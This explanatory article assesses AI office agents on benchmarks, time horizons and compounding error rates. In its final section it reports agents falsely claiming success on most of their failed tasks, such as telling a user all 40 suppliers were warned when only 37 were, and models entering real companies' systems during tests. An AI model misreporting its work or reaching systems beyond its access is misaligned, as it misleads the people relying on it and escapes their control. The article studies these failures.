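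A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It gave no score for any Gemini model. Argon and GPT-6 Astra have the same score on the Intelligence Index, so around 20% would be a reasonable guess for Argon, but models with the same overall score can differ a lot on a single test.

Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday office work, although that model completed only about half as many of these projects as Claude Fable 5.2. A company that wants to use Claude in the Gemini agent should therefore find out which model it would get.

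The projects are harder than normal office work in that few office workers ever have to produce an architectural drawing or an animated video. But a freelancer's brief makes them easier by explaining what the client wants and including the necessary files, whereas the manager who asked for slides about the warehouse provided neither an explanation nor the files. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required working with the client or a team.

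### Office tasks across several applications

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on tasks much closer to what Google promises. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, and they based the tasks on what Zapier's customers try to automate in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and personnel. The agent gets one instruction and then works alone in simulated versions of 47 applications, including Gmail, Google Sheets and Slack.

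In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with an event in Google Calendar. The agent has to find the company's rule on which meetings take priority, mark the lower-priority one as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers in the right Slack channel. It should also check the inbox, because an email may override the rule.

Software checks the final state of the applications and gives no credit for a job that is almost right. The agent also fails if it takes certain harmful extra actions, such as emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching one person.

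In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 9.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6%. Shepard and Salimans had added irrelevant records, confusingly similar names and rules that override other rules to make the tasks hard. When they added hints about which functions to use, even small models scored about 80% to 100%. So the agents could mostly operate the applications but had trouble working out where to look and what to do.

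By November, the scores were far higher. In Anthropic's comparison, a Google model called Gemini 4 Carbon came first on AutomationBench with 53.9%. The result is probably sound, since Anthropic had no reason to overstate a competitor's score.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | No score given |
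| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase, requirements met | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' own test of long pieces of office work that end in a finished product, such as a report. Carbon's 61.8% is most likely the share of listed requirements its work met, not the share of jobs it finished. Work can meet the requirements and still be noticeably worse to read or use. An Elo rating can reflect that difference because it normally comes from comparing two pieces of work and choosing the better one. Carbon and Opus 5.5 met about the same share of requirements, but Opus's Elo rating is 189 points higher, which on the usual scale means that judges would prefer its work about three times in four.

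It is unclear whether the Gemini agent can use Carbon. If its long jobs go to Argon, the figures in the last column are only a rough guide to its performance.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length is how long a skilled person needs. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write a curve of this kind is:

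P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. Employers usually want better odds. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 95% of the time only on tasks of less than 40 minutes.

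Newer models can probably manage longer tasks. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks the best models could finish doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

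The 12-hour figure is uncertain. By March, METR's older tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 12-hour figure between about 5 and 28 hours. The doubling time is much more certain, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

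Google's claim that its agent works for hours or days describes how long the software runs, whereas a time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but a slow agent could run for three days on something a person would finish in an hour.

METR's tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have answers that software can check. Newsroom America reported that in the November update, models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Progress may well be slower on deciding which of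 four delays the manager needs to hear about than on adding up the warehouse's budget, which software can check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined real work inside AI companies, using OpenAI's figures on its staff's use of AI and those Google published with Argon. His ratios imply that the models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

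Naam's comparison combines estimates that different organisations made in different ways. The staff may also have given the models some impossible tasks, a possibility Naam discusses, and the work was research, which is harder to specify than most office jobs. Even if the true gap were only a tenth as large, a benchmark would still be a poor guide to the length of job an employee can safely hand over to an agent.

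### What the tests leave out

A model's score depends heavily on the tools it has. In the April tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8% when Shepard and Salimans replaced the ordinary programming interfaces with Zapier's simpler tools. It reached 14.3% when they gave it only the tools each task needed. The same model thus completed about 50% more tasks with different tools, so Google's connectors and skills could make the Gemini agent considerably better or worse than a Gemini model on its own.

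Model routing could also affect how many tasks an agent completes. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved mostly different tasks, and Gemini failed 71% of those that Opus solved. A perfect router between the two would have completed about 17% of the tasks, compared with 10% for either model alone, but a bad router could do worse than either.

Even an excellent model can fail if the agent can't get the information it needs. In a test, the answer is somewhere the agent can look, but at the warehouse company, the latest schedule may be in a folder that nobody has shared with the agent, or only the site manager may know it.

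Most tests also leave out colleagues. A coworker agent can write to Maria when an instruction is unclear, which an agent in AutomationBench can't do. Asking might make the product more reliable than the test suggests, provided it recognises when to ask. But Maria may change the delivery date halfway through the job, or another colleague may edit the spreadsheet while the agent is reading it.

Real jobs also depend on weeks of earlier decisions. In *OdysseyBench*, Wang, Han and colleagues criticise most existing tests for using separate, self-contained tasks, and they designed their own around longer work in Word, Excel, email and calendars. METR likewise compares its tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do, not what an experienced member of staff could do. The Gemini agent's memory is supposed to supply this background, but a test that starts each task afresh can't measure how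 well it does so.

A company could learn more by trying the agent on 20 of its own past jobs, though even if the agent succeeded at all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%.

### Why small error rates spoil long jobs

Suppose the warehouse slides take 20 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. If a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at another, the whole job succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A job of 200 such steps would succeed less than 2% of the time. To get 90% of those longer jobs right, the agent would need to succeed at 99.95% of its steps.

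Checking helps a great deal. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds and c the share of failures that a check catches. If the agent can try once more after each failure it catches, and the check never rejects good work, the chance of success for a step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If an agent has a 98% chance of completing each step correctly, it has a 67% chance of completing a 20-step job. A check that catches half of the failures raises that to 81%, and one that catches nine in ten raises it to 95%.

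Checking only at the end works less well. If Maria spots every bad set of slides and has the agent start again once, she gets a good set 89% of the time. The agent also can't redo every step. It can recalculate a total, but it can't take back an email to the supplier.

The 67% figure can be too low because the steps in a real job are rarely independent. If every failure came from one job in 50, in which the connector to the budget was broken and no step worked, then 98% of steps and 98% of jobs would succeed. An agent may also notice an early mistake and correct it later, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

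When failures cluster like this, however, retrying is less useful. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, which makes its overall success rate 50%:

| Attempts allowed | Success rate if failures were independent | Success rate with METR's pattern |
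|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |

The agent never completes the hardest third of the tasks, so more attempts would not raise the last column above 67%. A person or a different model might be able to complete those tasks.

An agent that reviews its own work can repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. For example, if it counts unsigned orders as "committed" spending when it makes slides, it will probably do the same when it reviews them. Comparing the total with the figure in the accounting system would be a better check.

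An agent that often fails can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a job takes an employee four hours, the agent gets it right half the time, and checking takes 20 minutes. If the employee checks every result and redoes the bad ones from scratch, the average job takes 2 hours 20 minutes. The saving disappears if checking takes two hours, as it might for a long report with no sources.

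### When the agent reports success

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. In the April tests, Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. For Gemini, that is about 82 false reports of success in every 100 tasks.

Agents commonly dealt with only some of the items on a list, then wrote a summary as if they had done them all. If Maria asked an agent to warn 40 suppliers about a new opening date, it might write to 37 and tell her it had told everyone. Gemini 4 Carbon fails far fewer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nobody appears to have published how often it reports its remaining failures as successes.

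A company might reduce the problem with a skill that makes the agent end every job with a list of the files it couldn't open and the steps it skipped. Maria shouldn't rely on that list alone, so for the 40 suppliers she could also count the messages in the agent's Sent folder. AutomationBench grades its tasks in much the same way.

An agent may also do more than anyone asked. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests. Limiting what an agent can access protects against this kind of failure better than reading its reports carefully.
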